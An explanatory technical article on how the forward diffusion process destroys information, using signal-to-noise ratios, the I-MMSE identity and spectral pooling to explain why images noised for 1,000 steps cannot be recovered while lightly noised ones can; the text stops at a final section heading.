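# Information loss in the forward diffusion process and the recovery of signal from high-noise inputs

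## The forward process, the denoiser and what recovery can mean

A diffusion model is a machine-learning model that generates new data, most often images, by removing noise in small steps. Its developers add random noise to a large collection of real images, in amounts ranging from a faint speckle to enough to hide the image almost completely, and train a neural network to estimate the originals. The trained network can then start from random noise alone and, over many rounds of denoising, produce an image that looks as if it came from the collection. The method dates from 2015, and Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave what they believed was the first demonstration that it could produce high-quality images. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion build on it.

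A user of the Hugging Face forum tested whether a diffusion model can recover an image after noise is added, and reported the results in a thread called *A few questions about how (vanilla) diffusion works*. The user took an image of the sort the model had trained on, added all 1,000 steps of noise and ran the model on the result. The model produced a realistic image, but a different one. After only 200 to 300 steps of noise, it produced "almost exactly the original image". The user had thought of the noised image as an embedding, a code that represents the original and from which the model should be able to rebuild it. That idea is hard to reconcile with the fact that two random seeds turn the same image into two unrelated-looking fields of noise. Someone replied that adding noise is "a lossy operation", and that two different originals could end up as the same noisy image.

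Higham, Higham and Grindrod (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, got the same result with handwritten digits. They added noise to one digit for 500 steps, then denoised the resulting image nine times. None of the nine outputs resembled the original digit. So the forum reply was right, but "lossy" doesn't specify how much information the noise has removed by a given step, or whether what remains is enough for the purpose.

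### Adding noise

Write x₀ for the clean signal, which for an image is the list of its pixel values. The forward process is the fixed random procedure that adds noise to it. Each step shrinks the current image slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise:

x_t = √(1−β_t) x_{t−1} + √β_t ε_t

The numbers β₁, β₂, … form the noise schedule, which the developer chooses in advance. A sum of independent Gaussian variables is again Gaussian, so all the steps up to t collapse into a single jump:

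x_t = √ᾱ_t x₀ + √(1−ᾱ_t) ε

Here ε is standard Gaussian noise, with mean zero and variance one in every pixel, and ᾱ_t is the product of (1−β_s) over all steps s up to t. The coefficient √ᾱ_t is the fraction of the original's amplitude that remains at step t.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR, or γ) is the power of the remaining signal divided by the power of the noise. For data of unit variance, this equals ᾱ_t/(1−ᾱ_t), which *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses as its definition. Pixel values scaled to between −1 and 1 usually have a variance below one, so the true ratio for real images is somewhat lower than the formula gives.

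Ho and colleagues increase β_t linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. At step 200 the noisy image is 0.81 x₀ + 0.58 ε, with an SNR of about 1.9. At step 300 it is 0.63 x₀ + 0.78 ε, with an SNR of about 0.66. The forum user did not name a schedule, but if it was this very common one, the image that came back nearly unchanged had signal and noise of comparable strength when it went in. At step 1,000 the coefficient on x₀ is 0.0064, and Lin and colleagues calculate an SNR of 0.00004.

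That last figure is tiny, but it is above zero. In a high-noise input, one whose SNR is small but positive, the original still shifts every pixel slightly, and a calculation that pools thousands of pixels can detect a shift too faint to see in any one of them. A fully noised input has an SNR of exactly zero. The formula then reduces to x_t = ε, so the input is statistically independent of the original and no calculation can find a trace of x₀ in it. People tend to call both kinds of input "pure noise", but none of the common schedules that Lin and colleagues examined reaches an SNR of zero at its last step.

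### The denoiser, the posterior and the score

Many different clean images could have led to a given noisy one. The posterior is the probability distribution over those candidates, and Bayes' rule gives its form:

p(x₀ | x_t) ∝ p(x₀) · exp( −‖x_t − √ᾱ_t x₀‖² / (2(1−ᾱ_t)) )

A candidate scores well if it is common among clean signals, as measured by the factor p(x₀), and if the noise needed to get from it to x_t is not implausibly large, as measured by the exponential. As ᾱ_t shrinks, the exponential varies less between candidates.

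A denoiser is a function that estimates the clean signal from a noisy one. To train one, a developer picks an image from the training set, picks a step t, draws the noise, forms x_t with the one-jump formula and gives x_t and t to the network. The developer made the noisy image, so the right answer is to hand, and the training program adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its output and x₀. Repeated over millions of such pairs, this pushes the network towards one particular function. The appendix to *Zero-Shot Solving of Imaging Inverse Problems via Noise-Refined Likelihood Guided Diffusion Models* (2025) has the short proof. For any denoiser f, the expected squared error splits in two:

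E‖x₀ − f(x_t)‖² = E‖x₀ − E[x₀|x_t]‖² + E‖E[x₀|x_t] − f(x_t)‖²

The cross-term is zero because, given x_t, the deviation of x₀ from its conditional mean averages to zero. Only the last term depends on f, and it vanishes when f(x_t) equals the posterior mean E[x₀|x_t], which is the average of all the candidates weighted by the posterior. The remaining term is the minimum mean-square error (MMSE), the error of the best possible denoiser, which more training or a larger network cannot reduce.

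Many networks estimate the noise ε instead of x₀. Ho and colleagues trained theirs this way after finding in early experiments that predicting x₀ directly gave worse samples. As long as some signal is left, the two targets carry the same information, because an estimate of ε determines an estimate of x₀ through x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t) ε̂)/√ᾱ_t. But dividing by √ᾱ_t magnifies any error in ε̂, by a factor of about 157 at step 1,000 of the linear schedule. For a fully noised input, √ᾱ_t is zero and the formula is undefined. Such an input is pure noise, so a network can predict the noise perfectly by returning its input, without learning anything about images.

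The score is the gradient of the log-density of noisy data, ∇log p_t(x_t). It points in the direction in which a small change to the noisy image would make it more typical of noisy images at that level. Nobody can write down the density of noisy photographs, which makes it surprising that the score is within reach at all. Tweedie's formula supplies it:

∇log p_t(x_t) = (√ᾱ_t E[x₀|x_t] − x_t) / (1−ᾱ_t)

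The formula follows from differentiating p_t, which is an average over clean signals of Gaussian densities centred at √ᾱ_t x₀. Differentiating each Gaussian multiplies it by (√ᾱ_t x₀ − x_t)/(1−ᾱ_t). Dividing by p_t then turns the average over all clean signals into an average over the posterior, so x₀ becomes E[x₀|x_t]. According to *Physics Matters in PnP* (2026), Miyasawa found the result independently of Tweedie. The formula means that a network trained with an ordinary squared-error loss also yields the score, but only approximately, because the identity is exact only for the optimal denoiser. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) adds that the second derivative of log p_t gives the posterior covariance in the same way, so the noisy density determines both the mean and the spread of the possible clean signals. When ᾱ_t = 0, the formula reduces to ∇log p_t = −x_t for any data distribution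 and no longer contains the posterior mean.

The reverse process uses these estimates to generate a clean signal, starting from Gaussian noise at the last step and working backwards. At each step, the network estimates the noise in x_t, and the sampler moves slightly towards the corresponding clean estimate, then adds a little fresh noise to get x_{t−1}. Ho and colleagues use the update x_{t−1} = (x_t − β_t ε̂/√(1−ᾱ_t))/√(1−β_t) + σ_t z, where z is the fresh noise and σ_t its preset strength. The steps have to be small because the distribution of x_{t−1} given x_t is close to Gaussian only when β_t is small. In the continuous-time account of *Tweedie's Formulae and Diffusion Generative Models Beyond Gaussian* (2026), the score is the only thing a sampler has to learn to run the forward process backwards. The reverse process can also start from an intermediate x_t. It then produces one clean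 image compatible with that x_t, and a second run with different fresh noise produces another.

### Three tasks under one name

The minimum mean squared error (MMSE) and mutual information both measure how much can still be learned about the original data x₀ from a noisy input x_t. Mutual information is the average amount by which observing x_t reduces uncertainty about x₀. It is measured in bits or nats. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. Ho and colleagues wrote that the last noisy image in their design has "nearly zero mutual information" with the data, which means the two are almost independent. Mutual information and squared error are closely linked mathematically, but they measure different things. For example, the overall brightness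 of a photograph accounts for much of its squared error but is almost no help in identifying who is in it.

"Recovering the signal" can mean reconstructing the individual original, so that the output is x₀ itself: this photograph, this person. The test of success is the distance from that one image. It can also mean estimating the posterior mean, which is what a denoiser does in a single pass. This estimate is the closest to the original on average, but it need not look like a possible signal, just as the average of many faces is not anyone's face. Or it can mean drawing a posterior sample, one clean signal picked at random from the posterior. A sample looks like real data and fits the noisy input, with no promise of being the original. (Older work on denoising also looks for the single most probable signal. *Image Modeling* (2026) points out that the same network can serve that search or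 drive a sampler.)

An experiment on noisy faces shows the three side by side. In *Stochastic Image Denoising by Sampling from the Posterior Distribution*, Kawar, Vaksman and Elad (2021) added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.406 to celebrity portraits of 64 by 64 pixels, with pixel values between 0 and 1. After rescaling to the usual range of −1 to 1, that corresponds to about step 220 of the linear schedule, within the forum user's range of 200 to 300. A network trained to minimise squared error returned a face with soft edges and little fine detail. The blur comes from averaging, because where the candidate faces differ in a strand of hair, their mean is a smear. *Denoising* (2024) describes the blur of such denoisers in the same terms.

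Kawar and colleagues then used the same network, without retraining, to draw samples. Their procedure starts from the noisy image and repeatedly takes a small step along the score of the posterior, which is the score from Tweedie's formula plus a term that pulls the sample towards the noisy image. It adds fresh noise after each step and lowers the noise level in stages (204 in this example). Each run produced a different sharp, natural-looking face. The researchers subtracted several of these faces from their noisy inputs and tested what was left. In almost all cases, the remainder had the statistics of Gaussian noise of the right strength, so the test gave no reason to reject those faces. The test is weak, though, because the blurred faces can pass it too.

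The table gives averages over 64 faces at five noise levels. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures closeness to the original on a logarithmic scale. Higher is better, and a drop of 3 decibels means the squared error has doubled.

| Noise (standard deviation) | Roughly equivalent step | Posterior-mean estimate, PSNR in dB | Posterior sample, PSNR in dB | Squared error of sample ÷ that of mean |
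|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 60 | 32.58 | 29.39 | 2.07 |
| 0.203 | 120 | 29.08 | 26.28 | 1.90 |
| 0.406 | 220 | 25.78 | 23.24 | 1.79 |
| 0.607 | 295 | 23.93 | 21.52 | 1.73 |
| 0.702 | 325 | 23.27 | 20.90 | 1.72 |

At every noise level, the sharp face is further from the original than the blurred one. With a perfect denoiser and a perfect sampler, the sample's mean squared error should be exactly twice the denoiser's. Given the noisy image, the original and the sample are independent draws from the same posterior, so each has an expected squared error around the posterior mean equal to the MMSE, and the two errors add. Kawar and colleagues count a ratio below 2 as a good result, but it could equally mean that the network falls short of the true posterior mean or that the samples vary less than the posterior does. Averaging posterior samples brings the result closer to the posterior mean.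 In *Posterior Sampling for Image Restoration using Explicit Patch Priors* (2021), the average of 20 posterior samples of a deblurred picture was blurrier than a single sample and had a higher PSNR.

Neither output is the original portrait. At step 220 both are close to it, and a casual observer might call the sharp one "almost exactly" the same, although the sampler has supplied some of its detail. The two outputs differ more as the noise increases. For a fully noised input, the ideal denoiser returns the same average image every time, as Lin and colleagues point out, while a posterior sample is a new image from the whole distribution. A model can therefore produce a flawless sample without reconstructing the original.

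Evidence on how far each task remains possible comes from theory, experiments and released image generators. The forward process has an explicit formula, so some results about it can be proved for every denoiser. But no one has a formula for the distribution of photographs, so the exact noise levels at which a task becomes impossible can be calculated only for simplified, mathematically solvable data. Experiments that add noise to real images and then denoise them test the real distribution, but their results depend on the network used, and its failures are easy to mistake for a loss of information. Released image generators show whether a small amount of remaining signal makes a visible difference in use, though the schedule, the sampler and the text prompt all affect the output at the same time.

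## How much information about the original survives at each noise level

The noise schedule affects how much of the original survives only through the SNR. To see why, divide x_t by √(1−ᾱ_t), the strength of the noise in it:

y_γ = x_t / √(1−ᾱ_t) = √γ x₀ + ε, where γ = ᾱ_t/(1−ᾱ_t)

Anyone who knows the step can undo the division, so x_t and y_γ carry the same information about x₀. Two models with different schedules therefore lose the same amount of information at the same γ. *Posterior Information Dynamics of Diffusion Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) uses this rescaling to connect diffusion models with the Gaussian channel, information theory's standard model of a signal sent over a noisy line. Theorems about how much a receiver can learn through such a channel apply directly to diffusion models.

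### Neither noise nor denoising adds information

Because every step of the forward process adds fresh noise, a later image x_t depends on x₀ only through any earlier image x_s. For every chain of this kind, the data processing inequality holds:

I(x₀; x_t) ≤ I(x₀; x_s) for t > s

The proof takes two lines. The information that both noisy images together give about x₀ can be counted in either order:

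I(x₀; x_s, x_t) = I(x₀; x_s) + I(x₀; x_t | x_s) = I(x₀; x_t) + I(x₀; x_s | x_t)

The term I(x₀; x_t | x_s) is zero because x_t is a noisier copy of x_s and adds no information about the original once x_s is known. The term I(x₀; x_s | x_t) cannot be negative, so the inequality follows.

The same argument applies to any processing after the noise is added. A denoiser's output depends on the original only through the noisy input, so it contains at most as much information about the original as the input does. This holds for a network of any size and for a sampler that takes a thousand steps and adds its own random noise at each one. For example, the sharp portraits that Kawar and colleagues sampled contain no more information about the real sitter than the noisy portraits they started from.

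Training on many photographs does not increase the information that a noisy image carries about its original. It teaches the network which images are likely, the factor p(x₀) in Bayes' rule, and mutual information measures what the noisy image adds to that knowledge. With strong prior knowledge, though, a small amount of information can be enough to recover the original. A network that had memorised 1,000 training pictures would need only about 10 bits to pick out the right one and return a perfect copy. A text prompt that describes the original can add information that the noise had removed, because it reaches the model separately from the noisy image.

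### From squared error to information

The data processing inequality gives the direction of the change but not its size. In 2005 Guo, Shamai and Verdú, in *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels*, supplied the size. For any distribution of x₀ with finite variance,

dI/dγ = ½ · mmse(γ)

Here I is the mutual information between x₀ and y_γ in nats, and mmse(γ) is the MMSE at SNR γ, summed over all pixels. The identity, now known as I-MMSE, is surprising because the distribution of x₀ enters it only through the error.

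It is easiest to see why this holds when the signal is extremely faint. Suppose a value Z with variance v goes through a channel with a tiny SNR multiplier δ. The output √δ Z + ε has variance 1 + δv and is almost exactly Gaussian, because the noise is much larger than the signal. The information the output carries about Z is the entropy of the output minus the entropy of the noise alone. For Gaussians that difference is ½ ln(1 + δv), so the information is about δ/2 times the variance of Z, whatever the distribution of Z.

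For small δ, a noisy image at γ + δ is equivalent to one at γ plus an independent, very noisy observation of x₀ at δ. This extra observation adds information equal to δ/2 times the posterior variance of x₀ given the image at γ. The average posterior variance is mmse(γ), so dividing the average information gain by δ gives the identity. The argument needs Gaussian noise, which can always be split into independent Gaussian parts.

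Adding up the gains from zero SNR gives the total:

I(γ) = ½ ∫₀^γ mmse(u) du

Each small increase in the signal-to-noise ratio γ adds information about the original at a rate equal to half the best denoiser's mean squared error at that γ. This error falls as γ rises, so the first increases add the most information.

This links information directly to the training of diffusion models. If a network reached the MMSE at every noise level, the area under its loss curve, plotted against γ, would be twice the information. Kong, Brekelmans and Ver Steeg (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Diffusion*, built a theory of diffusion models on this observation. They also proved a version for a single image:

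d/dγ D_KL( p(y_γ | x₀) ‖ p(y_γ) ) = ½ · mmse(x₀, γ)

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. On the left, it compares the noisy versions of this image with the noisy versions of all images. The right side contains the best denoiser's average error on this image alone. Averaging both sides over the data gives back I-MMSE. For digital pictures, whose pixels take a finite set of values, Kong and colleagues integrate over all SNRs and obtain −ln P(x₀) = ½ ∫₀^∞ mmse(x₀, γ) dγ. The less probable a picture is, the larger its denoising error integrated over all SNRs.

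The schedule does not affect any of these totals, only how the loss of information is spread over the steps. *The Loss Floor of Denoising Score Matching* (2026) concludes that, with the weighting that I-MMSE implies, the part of the training loss that no network can remove equals the mutual information gained between the two ends of the SNR range, regardless of the schedule's path between them. The rate of information loss at each step can still guide training. In *From Atoms to Entropy*, Ambrogioni, Franzese and colleagues (2026) use strong simplifying assumptions to derive a rule for choosing training noise levels in proportion to the square root of that rate. In their larger experiments, the rule made training substantially more efficient on discrete data but was only competitive with existing practice on continuous images.

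All these identities assume the best possible denoiser. A real network's squared error is higher, so the area under its loss curve up to γ is only an upper bound on the information. Kong and colleagues found that published networks could do worse, at some noise levels, than the best linear denoiser, which uses only the mean and covariance of the data. Verdú extended the identity to a denoiser that is optimal for the wrong distribution, showing that half the accumulated excess error equals the divergence between the true distribution and the assumed one. *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) applies this result to image generation. Mutual information also doesn't measure how much computation it takes to recover the signal, so a noisy image may contain information that no practical algorithm can extract.

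### One Gaussian value

For most data nobody can calculate mmse(γ) exactly. A single Gaussian value with variance λ is an exception. The best denoiser multiplies the noisy value by a constant, and

I = ½ ln(1+γλ), mmse = λ/(1+γλ)

The derivative of the first formula is half the second, as the I-MMSE relation requires. The table uses λ = 1 and also lists the approximate corresponding step in the linear schedule used by Ho and colleagues.

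| γ | Roughly equivalent step | Information (nats) | Information (bits) | MMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 260 | 0.347 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 675 | 0.00498 | 0.0072 | 0.990 |
| 0.0001 | 955 | 0.00005 | 0.00007 | 0.9999 |

When the signal and noise have equal power (γ = 1), half a bit of information survives and the best estimate removes half the variance. At γ = 0.01, the best estimate is hardly better than ignoring the input and guessing the mean.

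These are averages over the data, and individual values can differ a lot from them. Kong and colleagues' single-image identity gives a divergence of 0.045 nats at γ = 0.01 for a value three standard deviations from the mean. This is about nine times the average, because few other values could have produced such an extreme reading.

Pixel values are not Gaussian, but the Gaussian formulas still give upper bounds for them. *Estimation in Gaussian Noise* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2010) proves that a Gaussian has the highest MMSE of any distribution with the same variance. Since mutual information is accumulated MMSE, the Gaussian also has the highest mutual information. The bound is often close. For example, a value that is +1 or −1 with equal probability is far from Gaussian, yet at γ = 1 its noisy version carries 0.486 bits, compared with 0.5 for the Gaussian.

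At low SNR the difference almost disappears. For any variable with mean zero and variance one, the information is γ/2 − γ²/4 plus terms in γ³ and higher. The shape of the distribution enters only at γ³, through the skewness. (The original 2005 paper had this coefficient wrong, and Guo, Wu and colleagues corrected it.)

### Pooling over pixels

At γ = 0.001, the noise in each pixel of a photograph is about 32 times as strong as the signal, and one pixel carries 0.0007 bits about its own value. Some of the photograph may still be recoverable, because it has many pixels and neighbouring ones tend to be alike.

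Take the extreme case in which n pixels all share one brightness b, with variance one. Pixel i of the noisy image is √γ b + ε_i. Averaging the pixels leaves the signal at √γ b but cuts the variance of the noise to 1/n, since independent errors partly cancel. Multiplying the average by √n brings the noise back to unit variance:

√n · (average) = √(nγ) b + ε

This is a Gaussian channel with an SNR of nγ. The average contains all the information about b that the pixels do. Guo, Wu and colleagues state the general rule that the SNRs of independent observations of the same quantity add.

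For 10,000 pixels at γ = 0.001, the pooled SNR is 10. The noisy image then carries ½ log₂ 11 ≈ 1.7 bits of information about the common brightness b, and the best estimate removes 91% of its variance, although the picture still looks like static. Multiplying the single-pixel figure by 10,000 would give 7.2 bits, which is too high because the pixels repeat much of the same information about b, so each additional reading adds less than the one before.

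Whether an image is lost therefore depends on its size as well as on γ. At the last step of the linear schedule, where γ is 0.00004, a brightness shared by all pixels in a 256 by 256 picture still has a pooled SNR of 2.6. At 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, it is 42. Real photographs vary less in overall brightness than this example assumes, so their SNRs are lower, but they depend on size in the same way. A schedule that hides nearly everything in a small picture can leave the broad features of a large one readable.

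### Why coarse structure outlasts fine detail

A photograph is more than one brightness, but the calculation extends to everything in it. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, from a few broad bands of light and dark to fine ripples a couple of pixels wide. The noise in the forward process has the same variance in every pattern. The signal does not: pattern k has its own variance λ_k across the data, and therefore its own SNR, γλ_k. If the data are Gaussian and the patterns vary independently, each is a separate channel and the information adds up:

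I = ½ Σ_k ln(1+γλ_k)

The shared brightness is a special case in which one pattern has variance n and all the others have variance zero. For non-Gaussian data, the formula is an upper bound, provided the λ_k are the eigenvalues of the true covariance matrix.

The best denoiser for Gaussian data treats each pattern separately. According to *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025), it multiplies the noisy value of a pattern by λ_k/(λ_k + 1/γ), where λ_k is the pattern's variance and 1/γ is the noise variance relative to the undiminished signal. Patterns with a variance far above 1/γ barely change, while those with a variance far below it shrink almost to zero. The cut-off is gradual, and at λ_k = 1/γ the denoiser recovers half the variance.

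In natural images, coarse structure has by far the most variance. *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models* (Falck, Pandeva et al., 2025) plots the variance at each frequency for images, video, audio and protein density maps. In all four, it falls by orders of magnitude from low to high frequencies, roughly as a power law. Fine detail therefore has a lower SNR than coarse structure at every step, and noise obscures it first.

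Suppose, for example, that a greyscale picture of 256 by 256 pixels has Gaussian statistics, a fixed average brightness and unit variance per pixel. If the variance of each pattern in the picture is proportional to 1/f², where f is the number of cycles across the picture, the coarsest patterns have a variance of about 1,900.

| γ | Finest pattern with an SNR above 1 | Variance recovered in the coarsest patterns | Information in the whole picture |
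|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 cycles | over 99.9% | about 15,000 bits |
| 0.01 | 4 cycles | 95% | about 350 bits |
| 0.0001 | none | 16% | about 4.7 bits |

When γ falls by a factor of 100, the smallest recoverable details become ten times larger. At γ = 0.01, where almost nothing could be recovered from a single pixel on its own, the best denoiser can still locate the main light and dark areas with good accuracy. At γ = 0.0001, it can recover them only faintly, but the 16% it recovers is still far more than the 0.01% it could recover if the pixels were independent.

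Detail disappears in this order because white noise is combined with this kind of spectrum, and a developer can change the order by changing the noise. Falck and colleagues also trained models with noise shaped to match the spectrum, so that all frequencies lost SNR together. Those models did about as well as ordinary ones on standard image benchmarks, so diffusion evidently doesn't need to generate coarse structure first.

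The totals in the table count every bit equally, whether it describes the grain of a wall or helps show that the picture contains a dog, so they do not measure how recognisable a picture is. Naming one of 1,000 equally common subjects takes only 10 bits, so losing 14,650 of the 15,000 bits could leave the subject of a picture intact. Premkumar (2026), in *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models*, finds that in models working directly on pixels, a large share of the information goes to small-scale detail that does little to distinguish one class from another. *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion* (2026) adapts I-MMSE to follow a single feature. Information about the feature grows with γ at a rate equal to half the amount by which knowing the feature would reduce the denoising error.

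### The high-noise limit

When γλ_k is small for every pattern, ln(1+γλ_k) is close to γλ_k and the sum simplifies to

I ≈ (γ/2) · tr Σ

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data and its trace, tr Σ, is the total variance of all the pixels. This holds for any distribution with finite variance. At zero SNR the best denoiser can only guess the mean, so its squared error is the total variance, and I-MMSE gives the slope.

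The right-hand side is also an upper bound at every γ, because the error never exceeds its starting value. We can use this bound to check the remark by Ho and colleagues that their last noisy image has "nearly zero mutual information" with the data. For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels with unit variance, the last step of their schedule leaves at most 0.09 bits of information about the entire picture. At 256 by 256 pixels the bound is 5.7 bits, which is tiny for a photograph but harder to call nearly zero.

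The formula is a good approximation only when γ is much smaller than 1/λ for the strongest pattern, which is a much stricter condition than γ being well below one. For the picture in the table, it gives 4.73 bits at γ = 0.0001, where the correct value is 4.65, and 470 bits at γ = 0.01, where the correct value is 350.

The best denoiser also takes a simple form in this limit. In terms of the rescaled input, the posterior is

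p(x₀ | y_γ) ∝ p(x₀) · exp( √γ x₀·y_γ − γ‖x₀‖²/2 )

As γ goes to zero the exponential tends to one, and the posterior becomes the distribution of the data. For small γ, replace the exponential with 1 + √γ x₀·y_γ and take the average of x₀. With μ for the mean of the data, the result is

E[x₀ | y_γ] ≈ μ + √γ Σ y_γ

The best denoiser thus returns the average image plus a small correction that is linear in the input. The correction combines pixels through the data's covariance matrix, which gives the most weight to the patterns that vary most in the data. *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026), a particle-physics paper, uses derivatives to prove the same scaling, showing that the best denoiser's sensitivity to its input shrinks in proportion to √ᾱ_t.

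*Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (Dodson, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared three denoisers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Two were networks, one trained on 50,000 pictures and the other on only 1,000. The third was the exact posterior mean when those 1,000 pictures are the only possible ones, so it can only output weighted averages of them. At medium noise, this third denoiser reproduced its own pictures almost perfectly and failed on new ones. At high noise, all three had similar errors on both training pictures and new ones. This is expected if only the mean and covariance matter at high noise, since 1,000 pictures are enough for a rough estimate of both.

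Similar errors are weak evidence on their own, because most of the error at these noise levels is unavoidable and could hide real differences. A second test gives stronger evidence that whatever was specific to the 1,000 pictures had little effect at high noise. The network trained on those pictures copied one of them in 92.2% of its samples. When Dodson and colleagues replaced it with the 50,000-picture network at noise levels corresponding to γ below about 0.014, the rate was 93.0%. When they made the same replacement at medium noise, the rate fell to zero.

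Information therefore declines in proportion to γ and reaches zero only when γ does. Halving the amplitude of a very faint signal leaves a quarter of the information, and halving it again leaves a sixteenth. A schedule that ends above γ = 0, as Stable Diffusion's does, always leaves some information about the original.

### Masking and other kinds of noise

Diffusion models of text often use masking instead of Gaussian noise. With probability m, the forward process replaces each token (a word or part of a word) with a blank symbol, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If a token has entropy H, its noisy version carries (1−m)H of information about it on average. In any one noisy text, though, each token is either intact or gone, whereas Gaussian noise leaves a little information about every pixel.

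When m reaches one, every token is blank and the input contains nothing about the original except its length. Masking models start generation from this state, so they can avoid the mismatch in image schedules where training ends with almost no signal but generation starts with none. Just before m reaches one, masking differs sharply from the noise used on images. In a text of 1,000 tokens with m = 0.999, there is a 37% chance that no token survives, and otherwise at least one token is perfectly readable.

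*On the Error-Correcting Effects of Stochasticity in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) proves that masking a single token also obeys a stronger form of the data processing inequality. If the chance that the token is still visible falls from α_s to α_t, the information it carries about anything falls to at most α_t/α_s of its earlier value. Pooling across tokens can slow the loss for a whole text, as pooling across pixels does for an image. A fact that can be read from any one of the 1,000 tokens, such as the language of the text, survives at m = 0.999 with a probability of 63%.

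Recent work has put these cases into one framework. Aharoni and Pfister (2026), in *Conservation Laws for Diffusion Models*, consider any noise that acts on each token or pixel independently and takes discrete data from clean to uninformative. The remaining uncertainty about the original must rise from zero to the full entropy of the data, so adding up its increases gives the same total for every kind of noise. For masking, with an optimal denoiser, the total is

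H(x₀) = ∫₀¹ Σ_i H(x₀,ᵢ | the visible tokens other than i) dm

Each term is the uncertainty about a hidden token given the visible ones, which a masked-text model is trained to reduce. The same law becomes I-MMSE for Gaussian noise, and it also covers noise that replaces tokens with random ones. *What Does a Discrete Diffusion Model Learn?* (2026) credits Jeon and colleagues (2025) with the first such identities for discrete diffusion and extends them to suboptimal denoisers.

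The kind of noise does matter for real networks. Aharoni and Pfister trained models with different noise types on artificial sequences, English text and CIFAR-10 images, and found large differences in how well the models fitted the data. An optimal denoiser would show no such differences, so they come from how well a network of limited size can approximate the posteriors each kind of noise produces.

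## Why a fully noised image cannot be inverted, and how deterministic inversion differs

A fully noised image has a posterior too, and Bayes' rule gives it in one line. With ᾱ_t = 0,

p(x₀ | x_t) ∝ p(x₀) · exp( −‖x_t‖²/2 )

The exponential no longer contains x₀, so it has the same value for every candidate image. This leaves only the prior p(x₀), the distribution of clean images before the input is observed. Seeing the noise therefore does not change how plausible any image is.

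The best a denoiser can do is therefore to return the data mean μ every time, with an expected squared error of tr Σ.

Lin and colleagues saw this behaviour in Stable Diffusion after fine-tuning it on a schedule whose last step has an SNR of exactly zero. They gave it the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse" with different noise inputs. At the schedule's last step, which is the first step of sampling, the network predicted almost the same blurry picture each time, an average of the images that fit the prompt. The outputs began to differ only at the second sampling step.

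### When a faint signal remains

When the SNR is just above zero, anyone who knows the noise ε can solve for x₀. If the forum user had kept the random seed, a program could have regenerated the noise, subtracted it and divided by 0.0064 to recover the photograph. At an SNR of exactly zero, the seed doesn't help, because subtracting the noise leaves nothing.

A network has to estimate ε, and solving for x₀ multiplies the error in that estimate by 1/√γ. This factor is 10 at γ = 0.01, about 15 at the last step of Stable Diffusion's original schedule, and 157 at the last step of the linear schedule. If the noise estimate is off by 1% of the noise's standard deviation in every pixel, then at the last linear step x̂₀ is off by 1.57 per pixel for images with unit variance. The squared error is 2.5 times the variance, so the estimate is much worse than ignoring the input and guessing the mean.

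The magnification does not itself destroy information. The errors in the noise and image estimates differ only by this factor, so the smallest possible squared error in the noise estimate is γ · mmse(γ). Near γ = 0, the best denoiser therefore estimates the noise almost perfectly but recovers almost nothing of the image, and both estimates come from the same posterior.

Generation still works despite these errors because a sampler moves toward x̂₀ in small steps instead of jumping straight to it. In the update that Ho and colleagues use, the coefficient on the noise estimate is about 0.02 at the last forward step, where sampling begins, so a 1% error in the estimate shifts the next image by only 0.0002. The network then makes a new estimate from that image.

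### The error of a posterior sample

An exact posterior sample has an error of twice the MMSE at every noise level, for any data with finite variance. By the same reasoning, the average of k samples has an error of (1 + 1/k) times the MMSE, so averaging 20 samples brings the error within 5% of the minimum.

For a fully noised input, the sample's error is 2 tr Σ, the average squared distance between two photographs picked at random from the data. This is also the expected squared distance between the forum user's first and second photographs, and a featureless average picture would have been closer to the original.

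### What the reverse process reverses

"Reversing" the noise suggests retracing the steps by which it came in. The mathematics promises something different. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, write the forward process in continuous time:

dx = −½β(t) x dt + √β(t) dw

This is a stochastic differential equation (SDE), in which dw stands for the random noise that enters at each instant. A theorem that Anderson published in 1982 gives an equation for the same process running backwards:

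dx = [−½β(t) x − β(t) ∇log p_t(x)] dt + √β(t) dw̄

Here dt is negative, and w̄ is again random noise. The sampler draws this noise anew, with no record of the noise the forward process added.

If the starting points follow the distribution of noisy images at the last level, the backward process reproduces the distribution at every lower level. Whole backward paths also have the same distribution as forward paths, so a run that starts from a particular x_t ends at a draw from p(x₀ | x_t), but it need not retrace the path that led to x_t.

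A single Gaussian value with variance one makes the difference plain. The forward process leaves its distribution unchanged at every noise level, so the score is always −x. Putting that into the backward equation turns the bracket into +½β(t) x. Because dt is negative, the value shrinks towards zero while fresh noise comes in, which is exactly what happens in the forward process. The sampler "removes" noise by adding more of it:

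x₀′ = √ᾱ_t x_t + √(1−ᾱ_t) ε′

This output is still an exact sample from the posterior, because for such data the posterior is Gaussian with mean √ᾱ_t x_t and variance 1−ᾱ_t. Its correlation with the original is ᾱ_t, which on the linear schedule is about 0.66 after 200 steps and 0.00004 after 1,000.

This resolves the puzzle in *A few questions about how (vanilla) diffusion works*. After 1,000 steps the posterior for a small photograph is almost the same as the prior, so the model drew a new photograph from nearly everything it had learned. The result looked realistic because the reverse process restores the distribution. After 200 to 300 steps, the posterior contains only images that differ from the original in detail, so any draw from it looks like the original. (Experiments at intermediate noise levels show how the one case turns into the other.)

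As the sampler moves from step 1,000 to step 0, the network's estimate at each step is an average of the images that could still be the result. Each addition of fresh noise makes some of them more likely and others less, and by the end the sample is compatible with only one.

### Inversion without randomness

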